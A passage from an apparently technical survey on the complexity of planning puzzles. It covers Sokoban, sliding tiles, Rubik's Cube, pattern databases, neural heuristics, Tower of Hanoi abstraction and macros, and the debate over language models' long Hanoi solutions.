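Shoham also wrote Curry, which learns without a neural network. According to *Curry documentation* (2021), training a deep network for a single level took five graphics processors 24 hours. Curry first solves versions of the level with fewer boxes. When it adds a box, it looks for the most similar position in its earlier solutions and tries the move it made there. *XSokoban* (Meger, 2025) reports results from March 2025 in which Curry solved all 90 levels with a limit of 24 hours each, but only 54 of them in the first ten minutes. The conventional solvers Festival, Takaken and Sokolution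 also solved all 90, in at most two minutes per level.

Recent work on learned search often uses Boxoban, a large collection of computer-generated levels. The leaderboard Wizwand's *Search-based Planning on Sokoban Boxoban 1,000 problems (test)* (2026) lists seven methods from May 2026, and all seven solve all 1,000 test levels. Their solutions average fewer than 40 steps, so these levels are a much weaker test than XSokoban. Language models have had trouble with even shorter solutions. In *SokoBench*, Monti and colleagues found that reasoning models did worse on simplified levels once a solution took more than 25 moves.

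### Levels generated at random

In his bachelor's thesis at the University of Basel, *Phase Transitions in the Solvability of Sokoban*, Hänger (2013) looked for a transition like the one in random 3-SAT. He placed walls, boxes, storage squares and the pusher at random on square grids, and varied the grid size and the shares of walls and boxes. No box could start on the outer edge, where it might be stuck from the start. For each setting he generated 1,000 levels and gave the planner Fast Downward, using FF's heuristic, 30 minutes per level.

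On a 10 × 10 grid with four boxes, every level without walls was solvable. The share of solvable levels fell most steeply between 12% and 20% walls and passed one-half at 17.2%. Average search time peaked at 20%. Extra boxes moved the halfway point to lower shares of walls, from 24.2% with one box to 19.5% with two, and by a roughly constant amount for each further box up to seven. If w is the share of walls and b the share of boxes, about half the levels are solvable when

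w + 1.28b = 0.22.

One more box therefore reduces solvability about 28% more than one more wall does. But the formula fits only 10 × 10 grids. On a 9 × 9 grid the factor was 1.06 instead of 1.28, and when Hänger used the 10 × 10 values on larger grids, fewer than half the levels were solvable. Even on the 10 × 10 grid, when he varied boxes and walls together, the point at which half the levels were solvable was 0.195.

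He calls the change a phase transition, though he notes that it is less abrupt than in SAT. His main experiments covered only grids of 9 × 9 to 11 × 11, too few sizes to show whether the uncertain range narrows as it does in SAT. The levels are also small. With m boxes on n free squares there are

C(n, m) × (n − m)

conceivable states, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m squares out of n. For four boxes and 17 walls on the 10 × 10 grid, this gives about 145 million, few enough that a planner can often search everything it can reach. As with Rintanen's tasks of 20 variables, success at this size says little about how difficulty grows.

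### What level designers contribute

Random levels rarely contain storage rooms and mazes like those that people build. A designer may start a box on a storage square so that the player has to push it away, bring other boxes through the gap and push it back at the end. Hänger remarks that solving such a level often depends mainly on recognising its creator's idea. After that, much of the remaining work may be routine.

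Solvers benefit from the same design habits. Meger points out that the storage squares in all 90 XSokoban levels lie together in a corner or a single room, and many solvers have special methods for this layout, such as Rolling Stone's goal macros and Festival's storage order.

In Culberson's levels, by contrast, nearly every box starts in storage and never moves more than one or two squares from it, so the number of stored boxes is almost no guide to how far the machine has got. The difficulty comes from the length of the machine's run, as in Bylander's translated tasks. Culberson notes that his constructions are very unlike popular levels, and he asks how hard Sokoban would be if all storage squares had to be next to each other. His proof does not settle that question, so his theorem does not show that levels laid out like the 90 are PSPACE-hard as a family.

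The 90 levels also have fairly short solutions, ranging from 97 to 674 pushes according to Junghanns and Schaeffer. For any family of levels whose solution lengths grow only polynomially with level size, deciding whether a solution exists is in NP. Since all 90 levels have known solutions, a solver never has to prove that a level is impossible.

Programmers had also worked on the same 90 levels for more than two decades, so the solvers might be good only at those. Sokoban Solver Statistics' *Open Test Suite* (2025) gives results for 10,083 levels from 90 collections, with ten minutes per level. Festival solved 9,636 (96%), so its methods work beyond XSokoban. But its success rate varied. It solved 99% of the levels by two prolific designers, who contributed 39% of the total, but only 59 of 100 in the collection Sokodeal and 23 of 35 in Haikemono. Sokolution, which did almost as well as Festival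 overall, solved only seven in Haikemono. All four programs tested failed on 323 levels, and Meger writes that large levels and many medium-sized ones are still out of reach.

Those levels may be intractable, or may need a feature nobody has thought of yet. Junghanns and Schaeffer saw no hope of solving level 50 with their techniques, but Festival solved it in nine seconds.

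## Sliding tiles and Rubik's Cube: any plan or a shortest plan

Sliding-tile puzzles have none of Sokoban's dead ends, because the player can undo every move. The best-known one, the 15-puzzle, has 15 numbered tiles and one empty square on a 4 × 4 board. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the empty square, and the aim is to put the tiles in order. On an n × n board, finding a solution is easy, but finding a shortest one is NP-hard. The same is true of an n × n × n Rubik's Cube.

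### Sliding tiles

Half of all arrangements of the tiles have no solution, and a simple test identifies them. Ratner and Warmuth (1990), in *The (n^2-1)-Puzzle and Related Relocation Problems*, give the test for boards whose empty square is already in place. It traces a chain from a tile to the square where that tile belongs, then from the tile on that square to the square where it belongs, and so on until the chain returns to its start. The board is solvable exactly when the number of chains with an even number of tiles is itself even. Swapping tiles 14 and 15 on a solved board creates one such chain, so no sequence of moves can restore the order.

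A board that passes the test is easy to solve by putting the tiles in place one at a time. Each of the roughly n² tiles has to travel at most about 2n squares, and moving it one square takes a constant number of moves, since the empty square only has to go around to the tile's other side. The solution therefore takes at most a constant times n³ moves. *Improvements in Sub-optimal Solving of the (N^2-1)-Puzzle via Joint Relocation of Pebbles* (2016) explains that Parberry's 1995 method finds such a solution in time proportional to n³. On a random board, the average tile starts about 2n/3 squares from its place, so even a shortest solution usually takes on the order of n³ moves.

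Ratner and Warmuth proved that deciding whether a solution with at most k moves exists is NP-complete. They start from a version of SAT where the task is to decide whether some assignment makes exactly two of the four literals in every clause true. Each variable occurs twice negated and twice unnegated. They first turn the formula into a delivery problem.

For each variable x, the delivery problem has two depots. One holds two parcels for the two occurrences of x, and the other holds two for the occurrences of not-x. A truck must drive along every one-way road exactly once, carrying at most two parcels at a time. The roads force it to take the parcels from one of each variable's depots to a first warehouse and those from the other depot to a second. Each clause must receive the four parcels that stand for its parts, and each warehouse has only one road to each clause, so two parcels must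 come from each warehouse. If we call a part true when its parcel goes to the first warehouse, the truck can finish if and only if some assignment makes exactly two parts of every clause true.

On the puzzle board, the empty square represents the truck and the tiles represent the parcels. Every board that passes the parity test has a solution of some length, so only the limit of k moves can enforce the rules about roads. Demaine and Rudoy (2017) later gave a shorter proof in *A simple proof that the (n^2-1)-puzzle is hard*, starting from the problem of connecting points with the shortest possible network of horizontal and vertical lines.

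Ratner and Warmuth show that it is still NP-hard to find a solution within a fixed number of moves, say ten, of the shortest. But they describe a polynomial-time algorithm whose solutions are never longer than a constant times the shortest, though the constant in their proof is rather high.

Much better results are possible for the ordinary 15-puzzle. Parberry (2015), in *The 15-Puzzle*, solved a million random boards in under a tenth of a millisecond each, using 4.7 megabytes of tables. The solutions averaged 65 moves, and the longest had 95. The shortest possible solutions average about 52 moves on random boards and never exceed 80.

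The gap also appears when several robots move through a shared network without colliding. Finding a workable set of routes takes polynomial time, but finding the best set is generally NP-hard, according to *On Computing Makespan-Optimal Solutions for Generalized Sliding-Tile Puzzles* (2023).

### Cubes with many layers

Demaine, Eisenstat and Rudoy proved in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Optimally is NP-complete* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether an n × n × n cube can be solved in at most k moves. Their proof starts from the closed-tour problem of the routing tasks, restricted to points on a square grid.

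Finding some solution is again easy. One can solve a few pieces at a time with short move sequences that leave the others in place. This takes a number of moves proportional to n², as the number of pieces on the surface is. *Algorithms for Solving Rubik's Cubes* (Demaine, Demaine and colleagues, 2011) reduces this to the order of n²/log n by solving many pieces at once.

The trick is easiest to see on a flat n × n × 1 cube, where each move flips a row or a column. Flipping a row, then a column, then the row back, then the column back repairs one small group of pieces. If three groups along the same row need the same repair, doing them separately takes 12 moves. Flipping the row, then all three columns, then the row back, then the three columns back repairs all three groups in eight. The full method combines rows as well as columns.

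A counting argument shows that most cubes cannot be solved much faster. An n × n × n cube has 3n layers and three ways to turn each, so k moves can lead to at most (9n)^k positions. Most of the pieces belong to groups of 24, with four pieces of each colour, and each group has 24!/(4!)^6, or about 3 × 10^15, distinguishable arrangements. There are about n²/4 such groups. For (9n)^k to be as large as the number of positions, k must be at least about

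12.88 n² / log₂ n

when n is large. Mrzyglocki, Rokicki and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Large Rubik's Cubes within a Factor of 2.37+o(1) of Optimal*, give a method that needs at most about 30.5 n²/log₂ n moves, which is 2.37 times this bound. Its running time is proportional to the number of pieces. The constant in the 2011 method works out at about 10^40, so that method was of purely theoretical interest.

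The factor of 2.37 applies to almost all cubes, but not all. For example, if a cube was scrambled with just three turns, the method could miss the three-move solution. Ratner and Warmuth's guarantee for sliding tiles is stronger in this respect, because it compares each solution with the shortest one for the same board.

The gap can be wider still when the puzzle's moves are part of the input, given as an arbitrary list of ways to rearrange the pieces. A computer can still decide in polynomial time whether a solution exists, but finding a shortest one is PSPACE-complete, as Demaine and colleagues point out.

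### Pattern databases

The 15-puzzle and the ordinary cube have a fixed size, so complexity classes don't apply to them, and how much work a shortest solution takes is a practical question. A program has to show that no shorter solution exists, and for this it needs an admissible heuristic, which is one that never overestimates the distance to the goal. If a program searching for solutions of at most 20 moves has made 13, and its heuristic shows that at least eight more are needed, it can safely abandon that sequence.

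Culberson and Schaeffer introduced pattern databases in the 1990s to produce such estimates. To build one, a program ignores some of the pieces, solves the smaller puzzle from every position, and stores the distances in a table.

A 2 × 3 board has squares A, B and C in the top row and D, E and F in the bottom row. In the solved position, tiles 1 to 5 are on A to E, and F is empty. This puzzle has 360 solvable positions. If the numbers on tiles 2 to 5 are erased, only the positions of tile 1 and the empty square matter, which leaves 6 × 5 = 30 positions. The program starts from the solved position and finds the positions one move away, then those two moves away, and so on until it has a distance for all 30.

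| Tile 1 on | A empty | B empty | C empty | D empty | E empty | F empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | – | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 8 | – | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 5 | 6 |
| E | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | – | 8 |
| F | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 | – |

Suppose tile 1 is on C and B is empty. Tile 1 is only two squares from home, but the table gives a distance of 8. One move takes the tile to B, four more bring the empty square around to A, one moves the tile to A, and two return the empty square to F. Any solution of the full puzzle also solves the version with erased numbers, so it must take at least eight moves wherever tiles 2 to 5 are.

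A program can build several tables, each keeping a different set of tiles, and use the largest value. It can add the values only if each table counts just the moves of its own tiles and no tile belongs to two tables. Otherwise it might count the same move twice and overestimate the number of moves left.

### Shortest solutions for the cube

In *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, Korf (1997) used this method to find shortest solutions to randomly scrambled cubes, which he believed no one had done before. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions, but its eight corner pieces have only 88,179,840 arrangements, each solvable in at most 11 moves if the edge pieces are ignored. Korf stored the number of moves needed for each corner arrangement in one table, and did the same for two sets of six edge pieces in two more. The three tables took up 82 megabytes and took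 about an hour to compute.

He scrambled ten cubes with 100 random moves each. One had a shortest solution of 16 moves, three needed 17, and six needed 18. The program examined between 3.7 billion and a trillion positions per cube. At 700,000 positions a second, that is between an hour and a half and 17 days. He estimated that a search to 18 moves would take over 250 years with a simpler heuristic that adds up the distances of individual edge pieces. People who follow a standard strategy usually need 50 to 100 moves, but they don't need such a search.

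Korf also estimated how much a larger table helps. Let N be the number of positions of the puzzle, M the number of table entries, and b the number of sensible choices per move, about 13 for the cube. A typical solution then has about log_b N moves. The average table entry is about log_b M, which reduces the depth of the search by that amount. The search therefore examines about

b^(log_b N − log_b M) = N/M

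positions, so doubling the memory halves the work. For his tables the formula gives 250 billion positions, and his program averaged 353 billion. Grumser (2022) built nearly a terabyte of tables in a thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and found that the relation still held.

*God's Number is 20* describes how Rokicki, Kociemba and two others proved in July 2010 that every position of Rubik's Cube can be solved in at most 20 moves. They divided the positions into 2.2 billion sets and used symmetry to reduce the number they had to solve to 56 million. The calculation took about 35 years of processor time, which Google donated. One position was already known to need 20 moves, so they only had to find a solution of 20 moves or fewer for each position, not a shortest one.

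A good desktop computer could find shortest solutions for 0.36 random Rubik's Cube positions a second, but solutions of at most 20 moves for 3,900 a second, more than 10,000 times as many. Twenty moves is still close to the minimum for most positions, since the team estimates that about two-thirds of them need exactly 18.

### DeepCubeA and its successors

Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, replaced the tables with a neural network. Their program, DeepCubeA, learned to estimate the distance to the goal without human solutions or strategies. In training, it scrambled a solved cube with one to 30 random moves, used the network to estimate the distance from every position one move from the scrambled one, and added 1 to the lowest estimate. If the lowest was 6.2, the network learned to give 7.2 for the scrambled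 position. The solved position always counted as 0, so the network first learned correct values for positions close to it, and these gradually improved its estimates for positions further away. Training took 36 hours and used ten billion examples.

DeepCubeA then searches with these estimates, giving more weight to the estimated distance to the goal than to the number of moves already made, so its solutions are not guaranteed to be the shortest. The table compares it with programs that find shortest solutions using pattern databases. A half turn of the cube counts as two moves here, so solving any position takes at most 26 moves rather than 20.

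| Puzzle | Average length, DeepCubeA | Average shortest length | Share of shortest solutions | Time, DeepCubeA | Time, optimal solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | 21.5 | 20.7 | 60.3% | 24 s | 2 s |
| 15-puzzle | 52.03 | 52.02 | 99.4% | 10 s | 0.002 s |
| 24-puzzle (5 × 5) | 89.5 | 89.4 | 97.0% | 19 s | 4,240 s |
| 35-puzzle (6 × 6) | 125 | unknown | unknown | 28 s | too slow |
| 48-puzzle (7 × 7) | 253 | unknown | unknown | 74 s | too slow |

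DeepCubeA solved every test position of all five puzzles. On the cube, 60.3% of its solutions were as short as possible, 36.4% were two moves longer, and 3.3% were four moves longer. The optimal solver was faster on the cube and the 15-puzzle, though for the cube it needed 182 gigabytes of tables and a good deal of mathematics specific to the puzzle. DeepCubeA was faster on larger boards. Its solving time grew slowly with board size, while the optimal solver took over an hour on average for the 24-puzzle, and up to five days.

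Later programs find shortest solutions more often. *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues, 2025) reports finding a shortest solution over 98% of the time on the ordinary 3 × 3 × 3 cube. Its program also solved 4 × 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 × 5 cubes in fewer moves than any other available solver, though those solutions may not be the shortest. *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) reduced the average time to solve a 4 × 4 × 4 cube from 331 seconds to 51 by evaluating the neural network less often.

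None of this guarantees a shortest solution for a particular cube. DeepCubeA's network overestimated the distance for about a third of the positions tested, so a search that relied on it could discard the shortest solution. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, penalise overestimates during training and obtain heuristics that are nearly admissible. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) presents a method with the same aim that does not use known shortest solutions. But a heuristic that has not overestimated in tests may still overestimate on other positions.

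### When the heuristic is off by one

Helmert and Röger (2008) show in *How Good is Almost Perfect?* that optimal planning often remains hard even with a nearly perfect heuristic. They consider A*, the standard algorithm for optimal search, which adds the number of steps taken so far to the heuristic's estimate of the steps remaining. If a shortest plan has L steps, A* must examine every state for which this sum is below L, since otherwise it could not rule out a shorter plan. The heuristic they consider is exactly one step too low everywhere except at the goal, where it is 0.

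Every state before the goal on any shortest plan then has a sum of at most L − 1, so A* must examine all of these states. This is no trouble if there is only one shortest plan, but the Gripper domain has many. In Gripper, a robot with two arms carries n balls from one room to another, in any order. If n is even, any even-sized set of balls can be in the second room after some number of round trips on a shortest plan, and there are 2^(n−1) such sets.

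The full count includes the robot's position and the balls it is holding. The robot is in one of two rooms. If it holds nothing, the balls have 2^n possible arrangements. If it holds one ball, there are n choices of ball, two of arm, and 2^(n−1) arrangements of the rest. If it holds two, there are n(n − 1) ways to do so and 2^(n−2) arrangements of the rest. The number of states is therefore

S = 2 × (2^n + 2n × 2^(n−1) + n(n − 1) × 2^(n−2)).

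If the heuristic's estimate is off by one step, A* must examine S/2 − 3 states. That is 125 states for 4 balls, about five million for 16, and about 5 × 10^14 for 40, though the shortest plan for 40 balls has only 119 steps. If the estimate is off by three steps, A* must examine almost every state, so the heuristic is practically useless.

A greedy search would have no trouble with the same heuristic, because an estimate that is too low by one everywhere still ranks the states in the right order. The search can go almost straight to the goal. Finding a shortest plan takes exponential work because the search must also prove that no shorter one exists.

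Helmert and Röger found similar growth in other easy domains. In the blocks world, A* with a heuristic that is off by one must examine over 100 million states to work out how to move the top block of a 15-block tower to the bottom. The problem also appears with real planners. Two of the best optimal planners of the time solved at most eight of the 20 standard Gripper tasks, while FF solved all 20 in a few milliseconds.

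This is a limit on a type of search, since shortest plans for Gripper take only polynomial time to find. A planner that detects that the balls are interchangeable can record how many are in each room instead of which ones, which makes even very large tasks easy. The result also does not apply to planners that use SAT solvers.

### Slack and deadlines

An agent tidying a warehouse or rearranging files seldom needs the shortest plan. If it accepts somewhat longer plans, the NP-hardness of finding shortest solutions to these puzzles is no obstacle. Anyone who argues that agents cannot plan because optimal planning is hard would also have to show that the agent needs an optimal plan, or one very close to it.

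Sometimes the length of the plan does matter. A deadline or a budget, like the fuel limits in the Mystery domain, turns the search for any plan into the question "is there a plan with at most k steps?", which Ratner and Warmuth proved NP-complete for sliding tiles. The simple tile-by-tile method answers this question when k is large, but it is not enough when k is close to the length of the shortest solution. The problem stays hard if boards of every size are allowed ten moves more than the shortest solution. Even an allowance that grows with the task may be too small. For example, a robot's battery may last for 1.5 times the shortest route, while its fast algorithm guarantees only a route at most three times the shortest.

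On the ordinary cube, a slightly tighter move limit makes the task much harder. Every position can be solved within 20 moves, and a desktop computer can find such solutions for thousands of positions a second. If the limit is 17 moves, about 70% of positions have no solution, and a program must search exhaustively to establish that. In 1997, a complete search to that depth took Korf's program about two days.

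The theorem concerns the worst case, even when the deadline is tight. DeepCubeA found shortest solutions for 97% of random 24-puzzles in about 20 seconds each, so it would have met the tightest limit on moves in almost all of them. Whether an agent can meet its deadlines therefore depends on how much slack they leave and which tasks it gets.

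## Tower of Hanoi: abstraction, macros and programs

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, A, B and C, and n disks of different sizes, which start stacked on A in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to get all the disks to C. Each move takes the top disk from one peg and puts it on another, but never on a smaller disk. Anyone who knows the method can produce the shortest solution, but its length roughly doubles with each added disk. In the 15-puzzle and Rubik's Cube, the shortest solutions have few moves but take a lot of work to find.

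Each disk can be on any of the three pegs, and the disks on a peg can be in only one order, so there are 3^n states. Before the largest disk can move to C, the other n − 1 disks must all be on B, and afterwards they must move again to end up on top of it. If M(n) is the length of a shortest plan, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1,

which gives 2^n − 1 moves.

| Disks | States | Moves in a shortest plan | Time at a million moves a second |
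|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 7 | 7 microseconds |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,023 | 1 millisecond |
| 64 | 3.4 × 10^30 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585,000 years |

The same reasoning gives a program that works for any number of disks. To move n disks from one peg to another, the program moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves disk n, then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. If n is 0, it does nothing.

With three disks, numbered from the smallest, the disks move in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1. The plan for the three-bit counter has the same pattern, but the planner has no choice of action there, whereas most Hanoi states allow three moves. A planner without the program has to search, and the delete relaxation is a poor guide. A relaxed plan moves each disk only once, because a peg that was free of a disk still counts as free of it after the disk moves there, so the estimate for ten disks is 10 moves instead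 of 1,023.

### Planning for the largest disk first

An abstraction hierarchy is a series of versions of a task, from a rough one that leaves out most of the facts to the full one. The planner solves the roughest version first, then refines that plan by adding the actions each more detailed version requires. In Hanoi, the roughest version contains only the largest disk.

| Disks included | Plan |
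|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to C |
| 3 and 2 | 2 to B, 3 to C, 2 to C |
| 3, 2 and 1 | 1 to C, 2 to B, 1 to B, 3 to C, 1 to A, 2 to C, 1 to C |

A plan with k moves leaves k + 1 small problems for the next level, one before each move and one at the end, and each takes a single move of the new disk. For ten disks there are 1,023 small problems with three possible pegs each, so the planner needs to look at about 3,000 positions. A breadth-first search of the full puzzle may go through all 59,049. The ratio between these two counts grows by half with each added disk.

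The saving can be much larger for a search that does not recognise positions it has seen before. If a plan has 30 steps with three choices at each, such a search may have to try 3^30, or about 2 × 10^14, sequences. If a hierarchy splits the plan into 15 independent pieces of two steps, the search has to try only 15 × 9 = 135. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* shows that, under certain assumptions, a hierarchy can reduce a search space from exponential to linear. Experiments in *Abstracting the tower of hanoi* confirmed that a planner gains less if its ordinary search would have explored only a small part of the space.

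Knoblock's *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (1994) presented ALPINE, a program that builds an abstraction hierarchy from the task description alone. In its simplest form, ALPINE puts all effects of an action on the same level and the action's preconditions on that level or a more detailed one. Moving a Hanoi disk changes only that disk's position but requires all smaller disks to be out of the way, so each disk can have its own level, with the largest at the top.

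ALPINE can also take the goal into account. If a robot has to move boxes between rooms, the doors are a detail to deal with later, unless the goal is to open or close one. Knoblock tested the program on Hanoi, two robot domains and a machine-shop scheduling domain. Building a hierarchy took 0.3 to 4.5 seconds, and his planner then found shorter plans with much less search than without abstraction.

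The rules guarantee ordered monotonicity, which means that refining a plan never changes a fact that the rougher plan has dealt with. When the planner moves disk 1 out of the way, it does not have to move disk 2 or 3 again. Fink and Yang (1993) showed that the rules are stricter than this property requires.

Ordered monotonicity does not guarantee that a refinement exists. A rough plan may send the robot through a locked door, and if there is no key, the planner has to go back and change the rough plan. It never has to go back if the hierarchy also has the downward refinement property, which means that every rough plan has a refinement. The Hanoi hierarchy has this property because the smaller disks can always be moved to the spare peg, wherever the larger disks are.

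### When a hierarchy makes planning slower

A hierarchy with both properties can still make planning slower, as Bäckström and Jonsson (1995) proved in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*. A small case of their construction has four switches, a, b, c and d, all off at the start. The planner can flip a and b at any time, but it can flip c only while a and b are both on, and d only while a and b are both off. The goal is to have c and d on.

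If the planner deals with d first, it switches on d, a, b and c, which takes four steps. If it deals with c first, it has to switch on a, b and c, switch a and b off again, and then switch on d, which takes six.

Larger tasks add more pairs of switches, each depending on the previous pair in the same way. In the good order, each new pair adds two steps. In the bad order, the planner has to switch the previous pair on and then off again, so each new pair more than doubles the plan. With n switches, the plan has n steps in the good order (40 for 40 switches) and 2^(n/2+1) − 2 steps in the bad order (2,097,150 for 40 switches).

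ALPINE's rules leave the order within each pair open, so it may produce either hierarchy. Knoblock pointed out that one of ALPINE's additional heuristics would merge most of the levels in this example, but Bäckström and Jonsson note that the problem recurs if every switch is part of the goal. An ordinary planner with a simple heuristic finds the short plan in polynomial time. Bäckström and Jonsson also proved that choosing an order that permits a shortest plan, from those ALPINE allows, is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can even guarantee an order that permits a plan within a fixed factor of the shortest.

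Bäckström and Jonsson still consider abstraction a powerful tool in many cases, but they doubt that Hanoi is good evidence for it, since they regard a puzzle with exponentially long plans as unrealistic. They also cite an analysis by Bacchus and Yang of hierarchies without the downward refinement property. If a rough plan almost always has a refinement, or almost never does, the expected search stays linear. Between these extremes, it rises considerably, and abstraction may even require slightly more search than planning without it.

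### Macro tables

Abstraction avoids most of the search in Hanoi, but the planner still works out every move again for each starting position. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, stored the necessary sequences of moves, called macros, in a table with a column for each disk and a row for each peg the disk may be on. In his table for three disks, AC means moving the top disk from peg A to peg C.

| Disk is on | Disk 1 | Disk 2 | Disk 3 |
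|---|---|---|---|
| A | AC | CB, AC, BC | CA, CB, AB, AC, BA, BC, AC |
| B | BC | CA, BC, AC | CB, CA, BA, BC, AB, AC, BC |
| C | nothing | nothing | nothing |

A program can solve the puzzle from any legal position without searching. It looks up the peg of disk 1 and runs the macro for that peg, then does the same for disks 2 and 3. A macro may move disks that are already on C, but it puts them back by the end. From the usual starting position, the program takes 1 + 3 + 7 = 11 moves instead of 7, because each macro leaves the disks on C and the next one has to move them off.

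The number of macros is the sum of the column sizes, while the number of states is their product. Twenty macros are therefore enough for the 59,049 states of ten-disk Hanoi. For the ordinary Rubik's Cube, with its 4.3 × 10^19 positions, Korf's table has 238 macros of at most 14 moves, and the solutions average about 86 moves. According to Korf's analysis, the search needed to fill such a table takes about as long as solving a single position without macros.

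Korf developed the method because the usual ones failed on the cube. In general, one cannot put the last pieces in place without disturbing those already there. He also tried four simple heuristics on a 2 × 2 × 2 cube, such as counting the pieces in place, and none had any positive correlation with the true distance to the goal. (The pattern databases he used in 1997 gave much better estimates.)

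A macro table works only if the parts of the puzzle can be ordered so that whether an action is possible, and what it does to a part, depends only on that part and earlier ones. In Hanoi, a disk's moves depend on the smaller disks, so the table has to order the disks from smallest to largest, the reverse of the abstraction hierarchy.

### Macros inside macros

A table for 64 disks needs only 128 macros, but the longest have 2^64 − 1 moves each. They become short if macros can contain other macros. For example, "move four disks from A to C" consists of "move three disks from A to B", a single move of disk 4, and "move three disks from B to C". There are six ways to choose a starting peg and a destination, so 6 × 64 = 384 macros with at most three entries each describe the whole plan for 64 disks.

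Giménez and Jonsson (2008), in *The Complexity of Planning Problems With Simple Causal Graphs*, use nested macros to separate two reasons why producing a plan may take exponential time. They compare two tasks that each start from a SAT formula with m clauses. The first is to write the digit 1 2^m times. The second is to write 2^m ones if the formula is satisfiable and 2^m zeros if it is not. Both take exponential time because the output is so long. If a program may write "2^m copies of 1" instead, the first task becomes trivial, but the second is still as hard as SAT.

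They then studied a class of planning tasks called 3S. Earlier work had shown that a computer can decide in polynomial time whether such a task has a plan, although the plan may be exponentially long. All variables in 3S are true or false, and their dependencies never form a circle. Each variable also has to be of one of three kinds:

- it never changes or never needs to;
- it can change back under the same conditions under which it changed;
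- it divides the variables that depend on it into separate groups, one that needs it to be true and one that needs it to be false.

A counter in Gray code belongs to the class 3S if each bit can flip either way whenever the lower bits have the right values. Giménez and Jonsson give a polynomial-time algorithm that produces a plan for any solvable 3S task as nested macros, so the only obstacle to solving these tasks in polynomial time was the length of the plans when written out in full. Hanoi is outside 3S because a disk has three possible positions, but an algorithm Jonsson published in 2007 solves it, also with macros.

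Macros do not help with every class that has exponentially long plans. In one such class, the variables form a chain, each depending only on the one before, and may have more than two values. Giménez and Jonsson show that deciding whether a plan exists is NP-hard for this class, so a shorter notation for plans cannot make it easy unless P equals NP. Researchers had already called the class intractable because of its long plans, but Giménez and Jonsson point out that long plans alone do not prove this.

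### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple published in June 2025, started a dispute about whether language models that fail to write out a long Hanoi solution have failed at reasoning. The study gave Hanoi and three other puzzles to models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models had to list every move without running code, and a simulator checked the list, accepting any valid solution, however long.

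Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond that their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point they also started to write less reasoning, though they were well below their output limit. When Shojaee and colleagues included the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same number of disks.

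Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment tested whether models could write out a long list of moves rather than whether they could reason. At about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk solution but not for a 13-disk solution. He concedes that most models failed with far fewer disks. He explains that they cut their answers short, and cites a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. He then asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, with answers of under 5,000 tokens, but he ran only a few trials.

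He also correctly pointed out that the study's river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Lawsen credited the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes him as saying he intended the reply as satire.

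Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the Hanoi tests with more than 12 disks from their revised paper. They kept their conclusion because the models made errors long before they could have reached the output length limit. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks, within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. This is strong evidence against the length limit as the main cause. It is harder to rule out that some answers failed because the model stopped early, though that would not explain illegal moves.

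Small errors may also add up. Lawsen calculates that a model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues answered a similar objection by running DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, and it still failed at eight disks. This does not rule out accumulating errors, because a model can make mistakes without random sampling. But a constant error rate does not fit their results. An average of one error every 40 moves would spoil more than half of all five-disk solutions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always got right. The same model also made its first error earlier with 12 disks (before move 50) than with ten (after move 100).

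Shojaee and colleagues reject Lawsen's test with programs because standard code for Hanoi is probably in the models' training data, so writing it shows little about reasoning. This is a fair objection to treating the test as proof of planning ability. But in their own experiment, the models failed even when the prompt gave them the method, which suggests that the models' main difficulty was carrying out a long procedure. An agent that can run code does not need to work through the procedure itself.

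The disk counts also apply only to models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and they do not measure computational hardness. Each move in Hanoi takes very little computation to determine, and the models did worse on river crossings with three pairs, which take only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of larger river crossings are rarer on the web. Lawsen points out that their blocks-world prompt asked for a shortest plan, which is NP-hard to find, although the simulator accepted any valid plan.

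### Limits on reformulation

The right description makes Tower of Hanoi easy to solve, but complexity theory all but rules out an efficient way to find such a description for every STRIPS task. Suppose a polynomial-time program could rewrite every STRIPS task in a form that some planner solves in polynomial time. Running the program and then the planner would decide plan existence in polynomial time, so P would equal PSPACE. The same argument applies whether the new form uses abstraction levels, macros or computer programs. Bäckström and Jonsson's 2011 result on compact plans makes it unlikely that every solvable task even has a plan with a short, quickly checkable description.

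This argument covers only methods that work on all tasks, so a particular domain may still have a good reformulation, though finding it may also be hard. The switches, for example, have a good order of abstraction levels, but choosing the best order is NP-hard in general. For a single task with a short plan, a program that prints the plan is an ideal reformulation, but writing that program requires finding the plan first.

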